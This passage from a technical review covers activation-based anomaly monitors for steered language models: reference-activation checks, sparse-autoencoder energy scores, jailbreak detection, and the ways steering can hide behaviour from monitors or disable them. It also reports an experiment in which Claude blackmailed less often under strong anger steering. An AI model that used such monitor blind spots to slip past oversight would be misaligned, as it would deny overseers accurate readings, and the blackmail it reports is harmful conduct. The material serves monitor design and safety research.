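**Comparison with reference activations** uses the whole direction of an activation instead of one feature. Dalili and colleagues use it to decide when to weaken steering. They collect activations from desired and undesired answers, link the two groups by an optimal "bridge", and use the bridge to weight each example. For a new prompt, they compute a weighted sum of its closeness to the examples in each group, then multiply the two sums. A small product means that the prompt is unlike the examples.

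The method then ranks the prompt against reference prompts. If r is the share of reference prompts that are closer to the examples than the new one, the method multiplies the steering strength by

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − c))

where c is a chosen cut-off. At c = 0.7, a prompt at the 85th percentile gets half the usual steering, and one more unusual than every reference prompt gets none.

Dalili and colleagues fitted the method on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and measured how well the ranking separated its questions from those in four other datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.84 and 0.90 for two sets of trivia and search questions, 0.98 for school mathematics and 1.00 for the MMLU knowledge test. The last two also used a different prompt format, so the method may have detected the format rather than the subject.

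Steering without the check cut accuracy in school mathematics from 48.7% to 1.3%. With the check at c = 0.8, accuracy was 48.6%, while the truthfulness score fell only from 68.1% to 64.8%. The formula implies that at c = 0.7, the check weakens steering on 30% of familiar prompts and lowers the average strength across all familiar prompts to 85% of normal, which matches the measured 85.1%.

A simpler version of the check, based on the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example, was much more sensitive to its threshold. Moving its calibration percentile from 98 to 99.5 lowered accuracy in school mathematics from 47.5% to 11.6%. The researchers attribute this partly to another mismatch. They calibrated the distances on questions with answers but applied them to questions alone.

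Both versions rescale activations to the same length, so they would not detect an activation that is ten times too long but points in an ordinary direction. A separate limit on length would catch it.

**Density models and reconstruction error** measure how improbable an activation is. A common density model treats ordinary activations as one multidimensional bell curve and measures the distance from its centre, allowing for how much activations vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a sparse autoencoder instead. Their energy score is

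‖x − x̂‖²/m + Σ fᵢ(x) log((1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ)

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, m is the median reconstruction error in its training data, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i and qᵢ is how often that feature is active. The first part is large when the autoencoder can't reproduce the activation, and the second when rare features are strong.

Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos in 80% of the words. The table shows how well different alarm thresholds worked, measured in standard deviations above the average energy of ordinary stories.

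| Threshold | Ordinary stories flagged | Stories with errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 100% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 88.6% |

When unusual inputs are rare, even these low false-alarm rates can make most alarms false. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, only about 4% of alarms at the middle threshold would be genuine, and about 31% at the strictest.

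Milder changes are harder to detect. When 20% of the words contained errors, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for the entropy of the model's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a detector that used only the number of extra active features distinguished successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones with 67.8% accuracy. This task was harder because both kinds of prompt are unusual.

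The formula suggests that the energy score would detect strong steering along a rare feature. A feature active on 0.007% of tokens adds about 9.6 to the score for each unit of strength. But a feature active on more than half of all tokens lowers the score, so increasing it could make the activation look more ordinary. Both predictions are untested, because Suresh and colleagues evaluated the score on unusual text, not steered activations.

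An unusual activation can also be harmless, since a typing error can produce one. An out-of-range reading is therefore a better reason to review a request further than to block it.

### What steering results imply for alarms

None of these probe studies raised a feature step by step past its natural range while recording both the alarm score and the model's behaviour. Claims about what a monitor would show in that case are therefore inferences from steering experiments.

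Those experiments suggest that a monitor's score can rise while the behaviour it should catch becomes less common. In the experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, Claude blackmailed less often once the strength of the "angry" vector exceeded about 2.5%. A linear anger probe at the steered layer would probably still have scored the runs at 10% highest.

A model's behaviour can also change a lot while a monitor's reading barely changes. Tan and colleagues restored honest answers by steering the model in a direction nearly at right angles to the natural difference between honest and dishonest activations. At the steered layer, a probe along that difference would register only about a twentieth of such a push. A probe at a later layer might register more if the layers in between converted the push into the usual signs of honesty.

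Steering a feature can disable a monitor on the same feature. For example, if a cap holds the feature at 11 and the alarm threshold is 12, a monitor that reads the activation after the cap will never raise an alarm. The monitor has to read the activation before the cap changes it.
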